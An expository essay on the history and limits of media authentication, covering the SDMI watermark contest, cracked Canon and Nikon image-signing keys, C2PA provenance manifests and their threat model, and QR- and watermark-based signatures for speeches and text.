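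The organisers disagreed. SDMI's executive director, Leonardo Chiariglione, reviewed 447 submissions and announced that three of the six technologies had survived, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000). He agreed that entrants had broken two of the others, but said his team could not reproduce one of those attacks on different music. Salon (2000) reported that one of the survivors was not a watermark, which implies that the other two were.

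Much of the dispute was over whether the oracle's approval was enough to show that an attack had worked. The researchers relied largely on that approval, but *Security Firm Claims Win Over Hackers In SDMI Challenge* (BetaNews, 2000) explained that SDMI maintained a file also had to sound good enough to expert listeners, whom journalists called "golden ears". This condition was reasonable in principle, since an attack that ruins the song has not beaten the watermark. But Salon found that the attack on Verance's watermark had failed the listening test by only two votes to one. For another of the four watermarks, SDMI's own listeners had accepted the sound of the team's entries. SDMI also used listeners to test the watermarks themselves, and The Register (2000) reported that it had already eliminated one of the four because they could hear it too easily.

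Craver and colleagues conceded that the debate about sound quality remained open, but they were confident that, with more marked music to practise on, their attacks would damage the sound no more than the watermarks did. They could not prove it because the agreement ended their access to the files after three weeks.

### What three weeks could show

A successful attack in a contest like this is strong evidence because, as Craver and colleagues point out, SDMI gave entrants less information than pirates would have in practice. Pirates would have had a player containing the detector, thousands of marked songs and no deadline, and would have ignored the agreement. Even so, the short clips were too few to establish whether an attack worked on all kinds of music, and SDMI was entitled to try the entries on other recordings.

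On the other hand, buyers could learn very little from a technology's survival. Two of the technologies were not watermarks. One was a method of recognising genuine CDs, and its oracle was broken, answering "invalid" even when the team sent back a correct example that SDMI had supplied. SDMI provided no music for the other, and the team decided it could not analyse that technology. One of these two was among the three technologies that SDMI declared survivors. For the watermarks, the contest tested only attacks that removed the mark. A pirate might instead have repaired the part of a watermark that compression damages, but the rules left no way to enter such an attack.

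Schneier listed prize contests as a warning sign in 1999, and SDMI's terms made its contest worse than most. Winners who took the money could not tell anyone how their attacks worked, so buyers and rival designers would have learned nothing from the best entries.

### The letter to Princeton

Edward Felten, the Princeton professor who led the team, planned to present the paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On 9 April Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, wrote to Felten, Princeton officials and the workshop's organiser. Oppenheim was senior vice president for business and legal affairs at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the US record companies' trade body, and wrote on its notepaper. As Salon (2001) reported, he argued that publication would breach the contest agreement and warned Felten that "you could be subject to enforcement actions under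 federal law". He named the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that restricts tools for getting round copy protection.

The team withdrew the paper and then sued for a ruling that it could publish. RIAA and SDMI (2001) replied in a letter to the judge that they had repeatedly said in public that they did not intend to sue the researchers. By then the industry had promised not to sue over a presentation at the USENIX Security Symposium, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2002), a digital-rights group that backed the case. Craver presented the paper there, in Washington, in August 2001. IT World Canada reported that Felten called this only a partial victory because he expected the organisations to keep trying. The court dismissed the lawsuit that November, and the team did not appeal.

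The industry may well have meant what it told the judge, but the letter still stopped the team from presenting its findings to a meeting of specialists in April, and the first public presentation came four months later. A vendor who can delay or suppress bad results can pass off the lack of published attacks as evidence of security.

### Cameras that vouched for their own pictures

Camera makers were trying to solve a different problem, which was that digital photographs were easier to alter convincingly than film. In Japan, insurers assessed damaged cars from photographs, and building firms used them to document their progress. Canon's *EOS-1D Mark II firmware Security Target* (2004) mentions somebody who had obtained a subsidy with an altered digital photograph of a finished building. Canon wanted digital pictures to be as credible as film.

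Canon's system used a message authentication code, a short value calculated from the picture and a secret key. Unlike a digital signature, this code can only be checked with the same secret key that the camera used, so Canon sold a verification kit with a smart card that held the key. The card recalculated the code and compared it with the one in the file. Nikon used digital signatures, with a private key in the camera and a public key in its Image Authentication Software.

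Both designs are vulnerable because they must keep a secret inside a camera that belongs to the person who might want to forge a picture. Petitcolas and colleagues had warned in 1998 that the tamper-resistance of consumer electronics was "a notoriously unsolved problem".

ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that sells computer forensics software, tested both systems. In November 2010 it announced that its researchers had extracted secret keys from Canon cameras and used them to authenticate altered pictures (ElcomSoft, 2010). *Nikon Image Authentication System* (Katalov, 2011) reported the same result for Nikon in April 2011. ElcomSoft withheld the technical details of its Canon attack but published forged pictures for both makes, so anyone with the makers' verification software could check the results.

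| | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| ElcomSoft's announcement | 30 November 2010 | 28 April 2011 |
| Cameras affected | Every model with the feature, from the consumer EOS 1000D to the professional EOS-1D Mark IV | D3X, D3, D700, D300S, D300, D2Xs, D2X, D2Hs and D200 |
| What accepted the forgeries | Original Data Security Kit OSK-E3 | Image Authentication Software |
| The maker's answer | An advisory to customers, with no repair | A standard message referring ElcomSoft to its dealer |

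Canon acknowledged in its advisory, *Alteration of image originality verification data*, that its kits could wrongly verify retouched images as authentic. It listed three generations of kit and told worried customers to contact their support centre. ElcomSoft wrote to Nikon's offices in the United States, Europe and Japan but received no meaningful reply. ElcomSoft had a commercial interest in the publicity, but the forged pictures were evidence that did not require trusting the company.

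Katalov said that to repair the system, Nikon would have to redesign how its cameras store the key, issue a new key, update its software to reject the old one, and admit publicly that its existing cameras had a problem. Rejecting the old key would also mean rejecting honest photographers' signatures, because nobody can distinguish a signature made by a camera from one a forger made with the same key. Kerckhoffs had insisted that correspondents be able to change their key whenever they liked, but the owners of these cameras could not.

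Schneier (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, recalled a paper he co-authored fifteen years earlier, which proposed linking records with hashes so that a stolen key would do less damage. One reader asked how much harder it would be to take a verified photograph of a doctored picture. Better key storage would not stop this analog-hole attack. Nikon later adopted a newer signing system, which failed in a different way in 2025.

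### What Canon's certificate covered

Canon's system had passed an independent evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a laboratory tests a product against a document called a security target and a national body certifies the result. The vendor writes the security target, which lists the parts under test, the threats they must resist and the assumptions the evaluators may make. These choices set the evaluation boundary, and the certificate is evidence only about what lies inside it.

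Canon obtained two certificates from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency. The first, in July 2004, covered only the firmware of one camera. The second, in August 2007, covered a larger system with encryption as well as verification.

| | 2004, certificate C0010 | 2007, certificate C0115 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | EOS-1D Mark II firmware, version 1.0.1 | EOS-1D Mark III camera and its firmware, two PC programs, and the smart card |
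| Outside it | Camera hardware, verification program and smart card | PC, operating system, card reader and storage media |
| Threats listed | None | Five, all from people with "no advanced technical knowledge" |
| Reading the key out of the camera | Ruled out by assumption | Not considered a threat |

In its 2004 security target (ST), Canon wrote "There is no threat that the ST assumes". It explained that the whole system countered the alteration of photographs and that the firmware did only part of the job. Canon required the firmware to protect the key, which it stored in disguised form, and assumed that the hardware was safe from direct attack while the camera was working. The Information-technology Promotion Agency's *Certification Report* (2004) records that the tests included taking a picture and confirming that a card with the right key accepted the picture and a card with the wrong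 key did not.

The 2007 evaluation looks much stronger because it covered the camera. Canon's *EOS Original Data Security System Security Target* (2007) listed five threats: falsifying pictures in transit, viewing them without permission, getting encryption keys from the smart card, altering the card's data, and misusing its backups. The key that authenticates pictures was in both the camera and the card, but its theft was not on the list. Canon reasoned that both devices resisted tampering, so it did not need to consider someone reading the key out of them. Elsewhere in the document, Canon noted that the card's tamper-resistance was not one of the security functions under evaluation, so the key's protection depended on a property of the card that nobody had to test.

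According to the Information-technology Promotion Agency's *Certification Report* (2007), the evaluators ran 48 tests, including 37 of Canon's own, and Canon's system passed them all. There is no reason to doubt those results, which showed that the system worked as specified against attackers who would not have known how to take a camera's software apart. The agency warned that its report "does not certify individual IT product itself".

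Canon justified assuming a weak attacker by saying that the system "does not directly handle information with economic value". This is hard to reconcile with Canon's own example from 2004, in which an insurance company uses the system to check photographs of an accident, because an insurance claim is worth money to the person who makes it. Assuming that attackers have limited skill also doesn't work for long, because one expert can extract a key and pass it to people with no expertise. Canon later warned in an advisory that information on other websites could be used to alter image data.

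The Information-technology Promotion Agency revoked the 2007 certificate on 1 July 2011, seven months after ElcomSoft's announcement. Its record for the product now refers readers to the vendor's advisory about the vulnerability.

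## C2PA manifests and the promise of forgery-proof photographs, 2019 to 2022

Canon designed its signing system with users such as insurers in mind. Later systems drew more on news and human rights work. Around 2011, staff at WITNESS, a group that helps people document abuses on video, and developers at the Guardian Project began building tools for trustworthy capture. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that they were reacting to claims that real footage from Syria and elsewhere was fake. They asked large technology companies, including Apple in about 2016, to put a similar mode in every camera, but were "too early".

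Deepfakes, in which machine learning gives a person somebody else's face or voice, spread online from late 2017 and brought the idea of signing photographs to a much larger audience. People could be fooled by a fake or dismiss a genuine recording as one. A signature helps more with the second problem, because a photographer can offer a signed original as evidence to anyone who doubts it, while a validator has nothing to check in a fake with no signature.

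In 2019 Adobe started the Content Authenticity Initiative with Twitter and The New York Times, according to *Sony's a7 IV gets anti-forgery crypto signature technology (for commercial purposes)* (2022), a post on the photography blog dgpixsnap. The BBC and Microsoft ran a parallel effort, Project Origin, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes C2PA as drawing on both. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, the chip companies Arm and Intel, and the photo-verification firm Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021, according to imgkey's *The C2PA standard*. C2PA dates version 1.0 of its standard to December 2021, and its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives 2.4 as the current version.

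C2PA reused existing technology wherever it could. Its certificates are the type that websites use and that PDF documents have used since 2000, and anybody can read the standard and build on it royalty-free. The standard would therefore pass most of Schneier's tests for spotting snake oil, but it has had less outside scrutiny than AES had before NIST adopted that cipher. In its September 2025 white paper, C2PA acknowledged that it had not requested any independent review of the standard, though others had published some. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026), a later outside study, advised against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence.

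### Inside a manifest

A manifest begins with assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. There are 20 standard kinds, according to the 2025 white paper, and anyone can define more. The two required kinds are a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the hard binding. A camera normally adds its model, the time, a thumbnail of the picture, and perhaps the location.

Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, the standard has separated "created" assertions from "gathered" ones. Created assertions are the signer's own statements, while gathered assertions come from outside the signer's trusted environment, for instance from another program. The signature protects both kinds against later changes, so a reader has to check which kind a statement is to know whether the signer vouches for it.

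The C2PA claim then ties all the assertions together under one signature. The hard binding contains the photograph's hash, typically a 256-bit SHA-256 hash according to *Origin Lens* (2026), which describes a phone app for checking images. The manifest is usually inside the file, so the camera has to leave the manifest's bytes out of the calculation. Otherwise the hash would have to cover itself.

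By 2025 there were five types of hard binding, partly because some devices cannot hold a whole file in memory. Since version 2.2, from May 2025, the basic type has also let signers leave out the parts of a file that hold conventional metadata. The hard binding doesn't protect the parts left out. A signer who wants to protect a caption can copy it into an assertion.

A manifest without a trusted timestamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. To get a timestamp, the signing device contacts a time-stamping authority over the internet, and the authority signs a statement that the data existed at that moment. A camera in the field may have no connection, so the standard allows somebody to add the timestamp later, as long as the certificate is still current. If a photographer takes a picture on Monday and gets it stamped on Friday, the stamp proves only that the picture existed by Friday,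 and the evidence for Monday is the camera's own clock.

C2PA describes an attack in which someone takes a video of a person making a statement, removes its timestamp and adds a new one dated after some important event, so that the person seems to have spoken in response to the event. The attacker must be able to edit the file and use a time-stamping server. To counter this, C2PA suggests signing the content together with its original timestamp, or depositing a copy somewhere that records the date.

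Timestamps also limit the harm from a stolen key. After ElcomSoft extracted Nikon's key, Nikon could not reject the forgeries without also rejecting honest photographers' pictures. Under C2PA's standard, a certificate authority can revoke a certificate in a way that keeps signatures with earlier timestamps valid. This works only if someone notices the theft and the certificate can be revoked. If it can't be, C2PA may have to remove the issuing authority from the trust list, which would invalidate every manifest that depends on that authority.

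The last component is the trust list, which names the certificate authorities a validator accepts. A certificate authority signs the camera's certificate, and a higher authority may have signed that authority's certificate. The validator follows this chain until it reaches an authority on its list or runs out of certificates. C2PA introduced a default list only with version 2.0, and maintained it unofficially at first. In 2022, when the first C2PA cameras were shown, whoever set up a validator chose which authorities it would accept, so two working validators could have given different results for the same photograph.

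### One photograph from camera to validator

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a warehouse fire with a signing camera.

1. The camera writes its assertions, including a thumbnail and the hard binding, lists their hashes in the C2PA claim, signs the claim and puts the manifest in the JPEG file.
2. The photographer opens the file in an editing program that supports the standard. The program validates the camera's manifest and keeps a record of the result.
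3. The photographer crops out two fire engines on the left and brightens the rest. On export, the program writes a second manifest, which records that it opened an existing picture, cropped it and adjusted it. This manifest names the camera's picture as its "parent", includes a hash of the camera's manifest, and has a new hard binding for the new file. The program signs it with its own key.
4. A picture editor uploads the file to a validator. The newest manifest, called the active manifest, is the one whose hard binding can still be tested. The validator checks its signature, certificate chain and timestamp, then hashes the assertions and the file and compares the results with the recorded values. It also checks that the camera's manifest is the one that the editing program recorded.

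If everything matches and the program's certificate leads to an authority on the list, the validator reports the file as trusted and displays its history. The editor learns that somebody cropped the picture and, if the validator shows the camera's thumbnail, can also see the fire engines.

The validator cannot recheck the hash in the camera's hard binding, because that hash covers the original file, which the edited file does not contain. As C2PA explains, the validator relies instead on the editing program's record that the picture matched its manifest when the program opened it. The reliability of the photograph's history therefore depends on the camera and on every program that signed it along the way having worked correctly and not falsified its records.

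The history may also have gaps. If the photographer crops the picture in a program that does not support the standard and then opens it in one that does, the second program has no record of the crop. According to C2PA's explainer, the signer of the newest manifest implicitly vouches for the crop, and people can still trust the file on the strength of that signer. If the cropped file still has the camera's manifest, the second program's record should show that the manifest no longer matches the picture.

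### One changed byte

Now suppose somebody changes a single byte in the exported file. The consequence depends on where the byte is.

| Changed byte | What the validator finds |
|---|---|
| In the pixels | The file no longer matches the hard binding |
| In an assertion, such as the camera model | The assertion no longer matches its hash in the C2PA claim |
| In the C2PA claim or its signature | The signature check fails |
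| In the camera's earlier manifest | The manifest no longer matches the hash that the editing program recorded |
| In metadata that the signer left out of the hash | Nothing |

Changing one byte of the pixels changes about half of the 256 bits in the file's hash. A forger could write the new hash into the hard binding, but the hard binding would then no longer match its own hash in the C2PA claim. The forger could correct that hash too, but the signature would then no longer match the claim, and making a new signature requires the private key.

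The result doesn't show how serious the change was. Swapping one face for another breaks the hard binding, and so does resaving the file at slightly lower quality. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that this pushes people who work with images towards soft bindings. C2PA also advises validators not to show users the manifest's contents if any part of the check fails. This prevents users from seeing false information, but after a harmless resave it also hides a true record of who took the picture and when.

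### A manifest copied onto another picture

An attacker might copy the manifest from the photograph of the warehouse fire into a photograph of a different fire, hoping the second picture will pass as the work of a trusted camera. C2PA acknowledges in its *Security Considerations* that this is easy. The attacker only needs to be able to copy the manifest from one file to another and get the result in front of people.

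When an attacker copies a manifest from one photograph to another, the signature is still genuine and its certificate still leads to a recognised authority. But the hard binding contains the hash of the first photograph, so the validator reports a mismatch when it hashes the second. The attacker cannot correct the stored hash without the signing key.

Only the hard binding provides this protection. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) reports that version 2.4 forbids using a soft binding, which can match several files, as a hard binding.

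### The attacker C2PA assumes

C2PA has published its *Security Considerations* since version 1.0, and the assumptions about attackers in the first edition are almost word for word those of the 2025 edition. The attacker can:

- obtain any published file and read its manifest
- use signing software, such as a photo editor, as an ordinary customer
- publish to a large audience, for example on social media
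- try to steal private keys, but does not have any at the start.

C2PA considers a fairly strong attacker, much stronger than the unskilled one in Canon's 2007 evaluation. Unlike Canon, it lists theft of the signing key as a threat. It also mentions an attacker who opens a camera and feeds false data to the processor between the lens and the signing step.

Besides attacks by quantum computers, C2PA excludes any attack that defeats the ordinary security of technology outside C2PA. Its example is a web browser with a built-in validator. An attack on the validator is in scope, but taking over the whole browser through an unrelated flaw and making it display a false result is not, because the browser's makers are responsible for preventing that.

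Most standards limit their scope in a similar way, and C2PA could hardly promise to secure every phone and laptop. But a viewer sees only the badge on the screen, which looks the same whichever part has failed. The 2005 security proof for Wi-Fi had a similar limit, and the KRACK attack exploited a step just outside what the proof covered.

The standard also does not enforce the secrecy of signing keys. C2PA advises manufacturers to keep keys in dedicated hardware, to avoid using one key for several purposes, and to revoke a key if they suspect theft. The 2025 edition added that C2PA did not yet specify requirements for issuing keys. C2PA's conformance programme, which began that June, addresses this gap. *Security Considerations* does not estimate how likely any of these attacks is, and its guidance is not binding on implementers. In 2022 a buyer would have had to ask a camera's maker how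 well the camera protected its key.

### What Sony and Adobe told buyers

In August 2022 Sony announced a signing function for its Alpha 7 IV camera and called it "forgery-proof", a term PetaPixel repeated in *Sony's Forgery-Proof Tech Adds Crypto Signature to Photos In-Camera* (2022). In the announcement, which Help Net Security published as *Sony in-camera forgery proof technology available for Alpha 7 IV camera*, Sony said that any pixel modification would "cancel the image signature". It suggested using the function for passports, insurance, construction, medicine, policing and the news media.

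This was a separate system for business customers, who needed a licence and had to build their own server to check the signatures. Sony's US press release that October does not mention C2PA, though Sony had joined the coalition's steering committee in March. The disclaimers in C2PA's documents therefore did not apply directly to Sony's system.

Signatures work well in a closed system. An insurer that issues the cameras to its own assessors can reject every unsigned picture, so a forger gains nothing by removing the signature. But the signature only protects a picture after it is taken. A passport office could be confident that nobody had retouched a signed portrait, but the signature would not show who had sat for it. News editors could not insist on signatures, because their pictures come from strangers with all sorts of cameras.

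In its American release, Sony (2022) instead called the function "forgery detection" and explained that a recipient could find out whether somebody had altered an image. That accurately describes a tamper-evident system, and it is no longer than the claim it replaced. However, the release ended with a link to a Sony page with "forgery-proof" in its address.

Two weeks later, Adobe announced that Leica and Nikon had built the C2PA standard into cameras for the first time, in exhibition models of the Leica M11 and the Nikon Z 9. Adobe wrote that the Leica gave each image a "forgery-proof signature" documenting the camera model, the manufacturer and the "image content", and that this "ensures an unbroken chain of authenticity from capture to completion". The chairman of Leica's supervisory board spoke of being able to provide "proof" that an image was authentic. Leica released its first camera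 with the function, the M11-P, in October 2023.

C2PA's own documents from the same period are more guarded.

| | Sony and Adobe, 2022 | C2PA, December 2021 to October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a signed picture | Sony: any change to the pixels cancels the signature | Validation will detect the change |
| Removing the record | Adobe: an "unbroken chain" from capture to completion | No protection against complete removal of the manifest |
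| Stealing the key | Neither mentions it | A thief can produce manifests that pass validation |
| Truth of the record | Adobe: the signature "documents essential information" | No judgement on whether provenance data are "true" |

The two columns agree in the first row. In the other rows, a customer who had read only the advertising would not have known there was anything to ask about.

### How much of the omission was C2PA's

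The disclaimers were available before the advertising. Version 1.0 of the specification included the principle that C2PA should make no "value judgments" about whether provenance data are good or bad. The first *Security Considerations* had the sentence about complete removal. The explainer from October 2022, the month of Adobe's announcement, repeated that C2PA checks only whether the data belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering. Adobe had helped to found the coalition and led the Content Authenticity Initiative, so it was well placed to know about these disclaimers.

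In Adobe's defence, a press release is short, and "forgery-proof signature" is close to the truth if it refers only to the signature. The phrase about an unbroken chain is harder to defend. C2PA itself says that anyone can delete the chain and that a photograph can pass validation even if some of its edits are missing from the record, so most of the fault lies in the promotion.

Some of the confusion comes from the standard's vocabulary. C2PA's glossary defines "authenticity" as a set of facts that software can verify "as not having been tampered with", so a signed false statement counts as authentic. A reader of Adobe's announcement would have taken the word in its everyday sense, as would most people who see it in the names of both organisations. "Trusted", the highest grade a validator gives, refers to the signer's certificate but is easily read as describing the picture.

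C2PA's advice on unsigned pictures is also inconsistent. Its explainer tells readers to assume nothing about the trustworthiness of a file that lacks a Content Credential. Its July 2026 deployment guidance tells organisations choosing products to treat content with missing credentials "cautiously". The same guidance warns that taking a screenshot or re-exporting a file can remove the credentials, so an organisation that follows it will be cautious about many genuine photographs.

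Sony's wording has become more modest since 2022. The company, which was co-chair of C2PA's steering committee in December 2026, offers photographers "a clearer basis for trust in your work" on the page for its current signing service, *Camera Authenticity Solution*. It now also advertises a check that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a flat screen, which no signature can establish by itself.

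## Signatures carried in QR codes and in text, 2022 to 2026

A C2PA manifest is separate from the picture, so a website can remove it without changing how the picture looks. In July 2022, Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed WordSig, a scheme that puts a visible signature in the video itself. The speaker holds the key, and neither the camera nor the website has to support the scheme.

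### How WordSig works

Critch's example is a woman called Jane, who speaks to a camera with her phone's screen in view.

1. The phone shows a QR code containing Jane's certificate, which gives her name and public key. She signs it with her own private key, and other people or authorities may sign it too.
2. As she talks, the phone divides her words into lines of two seconds each. For every line it shows a new QR code and the same words in ordinary writing.
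3. Each code holds the words of the current line and a signature on the words of the previous line.
4. A viewer scans the video with an app. The app checks the certificate and, if the viewer has never accepted it before, asks whether to trust it. It also warns a viewer who already trusts a different certificate under the same name.
5. For each line, the app checks that the writing on screen matches the code and that the signature fits the words.

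Without Jane's private key, nobody can make a valid code that attributes new words to her. The title of Critch's paper describes "self-identification that's impossible to deepfake", and in this narrow sense the claim is as reliable as the signature method, which is standard.

WordSig signs only the speaker's words, and Critch chose the name as a reminder of this, but most readers will take the paper's title more broadly. In one example from his list of limits, a police chief points at the man next to her and says "This man is not a fugitive". An editor could replace the man with a fugitive, and the signature would remain valid. Most people would call the result a deepfake. Critch's remedy is for the chief to name the man aloud.

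Anyone can also make a certificate with a famous name on it, so viewers have no protection if they accept an unknown certificate without good reason to trust it. Critch suggests reminders in the app and a network of certificate authorities like the one for websites. He relies on app stores to keep out fake scanning apps. Jane can sign without any platform's help, but her viewers still depend on outside organisations such as app stores.

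Critch also explains that WordSig cannot expose a fake that is not presented as signed. For example, someone who fakes a video of a politician taking a bribe will not show the politician holding up a code.

### What each signature covers

Critch writes that his design leaves editors "unable to copy and paste words out of context of the preceding words", but the algorithm he printed does not achieve this. Its signing step takes only the words of a single line, so the signature does not cover the earlier lines, the line's position in the speech or the date. A valid signature shows that Jane signed those two seconds of words at some time, but not what she had said just before them.

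A later version could have each signature also cover the preceding lines, and other researchers have since done something similar. Critch published a design and a mock-up, not a tested product. Schwartz, Yan and colleagues (2025) write in *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures (Extended Version)* that he "does not evaluate the concept".

### Replay

Critch hoped that leaders would use WordSig for announcements such as "We are not at war". But if war breaks out a year later, a recording of that announcement will still pass every check, because the president really did sign those words. Cryptographers have three standard defences against this kind of replay:

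- A fresh challenge. The person checking sends a random number, and the signer has to include it in what they sign. An old signature contains the wrong number.
- A timestamp. The signer includes the time, and the person checking rejects anything too old.
- A named audience. The signer states whom the message is for, so anybody else who receives it knows that somebody has passed it on.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a system that uses close relatives of all three. The system controls what AI agents may do on a user's behalf, and attackers might capture a genuine command and send it again. Each command therefore carries a code calculated from the user's identity, the session, the time and a number that the user's software never repeats. Every command passes through the server, which lets it reject any that is more than 300 seconds old, belongs to another user's session or contains a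 number it has already received.

WordSig's printed algorithms include none of these defences, and the only date in them is a certificate's revocation date. Two of the three would not suit a public speech, because viewers cannot send a challenge to the speaker after the speech is over, and the speech has no specific intended recipient. A signed date would suit it well. It would not stop people from reposting an old clip, but the app could show viewers how old the clip was. Without a signed date, a speaker can still say the date aloud so that the signature for that line covers it.

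Long before deepfakes, researchers looked for ways to establish when a recording was made. *Improvements to time bracketed authentication* (2003), which concerns recordings such as police interviews, proposes lighting the room partly with lamps that respond to the speakers' voices and to an outside radio signal. Nobody can know a live broadcast in advance, so its effect on the light would be evidence that the recording was not made before the broadcast.

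### Signing the sound and the face

*Is this my president speaking?* (Shahid and Roy, 2023) raises two objections to signing a transcript. First, speech-to-text software may transcribe the speech differently at the podium and from a noisy recording, which would cause false alarms. Second, a transcript leaves out tone, pitch and speed. A well-known doctored video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi was slowed down to make her seem drunk, without changing a word.

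Shahid and Roy's system, TalkLock, signs a description of the sound. A device near the speaker calculates 150 numbers for each second of speech. Every QR code contains the numbers for the previous two seconds, a serial number and a signature over all of it. The serial numbers show whether someone has reordered the speech. An attacker might still reuse an old code with the right serial number, so Shahid and Roy made neighbouring codes overlap. A code from another speech will not match the codes on either side of it. The codes do not include a date, and the serial numbers start again after 65,536 codes, or about 18 hours at one code a second.

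A speech sounds different at the podium and at the back of the hall, so the numbers never match exactly and a neural network has to judge whether they are close enough. The signature in the code is still either valid or invalid, but the network's judgement about the speech has an error rate. Shahid and Roy report 94.4 per cent accuracy for TalkLock in their abstract, but it was 85 per cent in their test with four people speaking live. Loud applause near the person recording can make a genuine speech look altered. TalkLock's result is useful evidence for an investigator, but it falls well short of the "tamper-proofing" in the paper's subtitle.

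Schwartz and colleagues, at Columbia University and MIT, built VeriLight to authenticate the visual part of speech videos. A camera films the speaker while a projector shines faint patterns onto a nearby surface, such as the podium or a curtain. The patterns are invisible to the audience but show up in recordings, and they encode a compressed description of the speaker's face and lip movements. VeriLight caught every falsified video in the main tests, but it did less well when an editor had changed as little as 1.35 seconds.

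A recording can pick up only a few hundred bits a second from VeriLight's light, too few for a public-key signature. VeriLight therefore uses a message authentication code, as Canon's cameras did, so anyone who holds the key to check a code could also make one. Schwartz and colleagues propose keeping the key in a secure online service, which means viewers have to rely on the service's answer.

| | WordSig | TalkLock | VeriLight |
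|---|---|---|---|
| What each signature or code covers | The words of one two-second line | The sound of two seconds and a serial number | Face and lip movements over 4.5 seconds, a window number, the date and the device |
| How the content is compared | Exact match of text | Neural network | Similarity above a threshold |
| Who can check it | Anyone with the public key | Anyone can check the signature, but the network's settings are secret | A service that holds the secret key |

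### The case for signing at the scene

These three systems work without help from the people who film a speech or the websites that show it. Critch points out that many news agencies record the same press conference, and a signature displayed there reaches all of them without any agreement on a common standard. C2PA, by contrast, needs a camera and editing software that support it, and a website that keeps the manifest. Schwartz and colleagues argue that nobody can expect a large audience to bring special cameras, and that a forger has no reason to use a tool that labels fakes. They add that compression breaks a hard binding but not a signature that describes what the speaker did.

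This independence requires the speaker to use awkward equipment. Schwartz and colleagues cite earlier tests in which a QR code had to be more than 20 centimetres square for all devices to read it from up to 3 metres away and 45 degrees to the side. Shahid and Roy reported reading 3-inch codes from more than 20 feet, though with only a few devices. VeriLight has no visible code, but Schwartz and colleagues assumed a steady camera within 3 metres of the speaker.

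Distance matters because Schwartz and colleagues treat any video without an intact signature as untrustworthy, so a genuine recording from the twentieth row would be as suspect as a fake. The case for these tools is therefore strongest for a press conference, where the cameras are close and the speaker signs every time, and weak for a rally.

### Codes on documents

Organisations also print signed QR codes on documents, where copying is even easier. Anyone can scan the code on a genuine certificate and print it on a false one, and the signature will still be valid. Issuing each code only once helps less than it seems, because someone who finds the same code on two documents knows one is a copy but can't tell which.

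The usual solution is to sign the document's text. Unmitigated Risk's *What Makes a QR Code Verifiable?* gives the example of an identity card whose code contains a signature over the card's machine-readable text. If somebody copies that code onto a card with another name, the name will not match the signed text. This works only if the person checking compares the two. A green tick on a phone means only that the code is genuine, so the document it is printed on may still be fake.

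Revocation is another problem for codes that people can check offline. To stop criminals from sticking fake codes on parking machines, Jonderko and Wodo (2026), in *Secure QR Codes*, put a signature and a certificate into an ordinary QR code so that a phone could check it offline. But an offline phone cannot check whether the key was recently stolen. They then proposed a second version that looks up the key online. An ordinary phone camera can still open it as a normal link.

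### Why a code survives when a file signature fails

Kodathala's system also issues a receipt for each command as a QR code that people can forward or paste into other documents. He compared it with an ordinary signature on the image file and with three kinds of invisible watermark, using 25 trials for each method and eight kinds of handling.

| Handling | QR receipt | Signature on the file |
|---|---|---|
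| None | 92% | 100% |
| JPEG compression, four levels | 92% at each level | 0% |
| Shrinking to half size | 100% | 0% |
| Screenshot | 96% | 0% |
| Cropping by 10 per cent | 96% | 0% |

*Share of 25 trials in which the receipt or signature still passed the check.*

The file signature verified only on the untouched file. The three watermarks survived at least mild compression, but all failed after a screenshot or a crop. The QR receipt passed 94 per cent of the time on average, because QR codes contain patterns that help a reader find them and enough spare data to rebuild up to about 30 per cent of the code. With only 25 trials, differences between 92 and 100 per cent could be due to chance, but the gap between the QR receipt and the file signature is too large for that.

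The file signature covers the whole image, while the code in the receipt covers the user's identity, the message's identity and a hash of the message. The code does not cover the picture in which it appears, so it survives changes to the picture.

The receipt also uses a shared secret key instead of a public one. Kodathala acknowledges that the system's operator could make a valid receipt for a command nobody sent, so a receipt cannot settle a dispute with the operator. His term "signed QR code" suggests a stronger guarantee than this.

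### A signature inside a watermark

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking*, tried to combine a public-key signature with the durability of a watermark. With most video watermarks, anyone who has the tool to detect the mark can also work out how to add it. Yang and Liu hid a complete signature in a video's colour information, so that anyone with the public key can check it but only the signer can create a new one.

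Yang and Liu tested the scheme on 1,000 video clips. For 993 of the clips, they produced a marked video whose signature verified, and in 1,000 attempts the checker never accepted a wrong key. On three clips, the signature also survived playback on a screen and re-recording by software. They have not tested filming a screen with a camera or uploading to social media.

Yang and Liu state clearly that their signature "binds the message bytes, not the surrounding pixels". Researchers have known since 2000 about the copy attack, in which an attacker estimates the watermark in one video or picture and adds it to another. Against Yang and Liu's scheme, this attack would put a genuine signature in footage that the signer never saw. C2PA's hard binding prevents the equivalent attack with manifests, but it does so by failing whenever the file changes.

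One way to tie a signed message to its video is to include a description of the video that stays the same after compression but differs from one video to the next. Yang and Liu tested this with six clips by moving each clip's message to each of the other five, and the checker rejected all 30 combinations. They say they do not know how well this would work against an attacker who searches a large collection for a video with a matching description, and they make no claim that depends on it.

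Yang and Liu also say that a failed check is "not evidence of forgery", because heavy compression, the wrong key or an unmarked video would give the same result.

### Signed text

Sellers of signed text make bolder promises. Encypher's chief executive, Svilich, told The Innovator that his company's method involves "No false positives or guesswork". Encypher says it can put an "unforgeable" mark in every sentence as well as every article. The company also works with C2PA, which in January 2026 published a way to add manifests to plain text.

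Plain text has no separate place to store a manifest, so C2PA puts it in characters that readers can't see. Unicode, the standard that gives every letter and symbol a number, includes 256 characters called variation selectors, which tell software which version of the preceding character to display. C2PA encodes the manifest with these selectors, one per byte.

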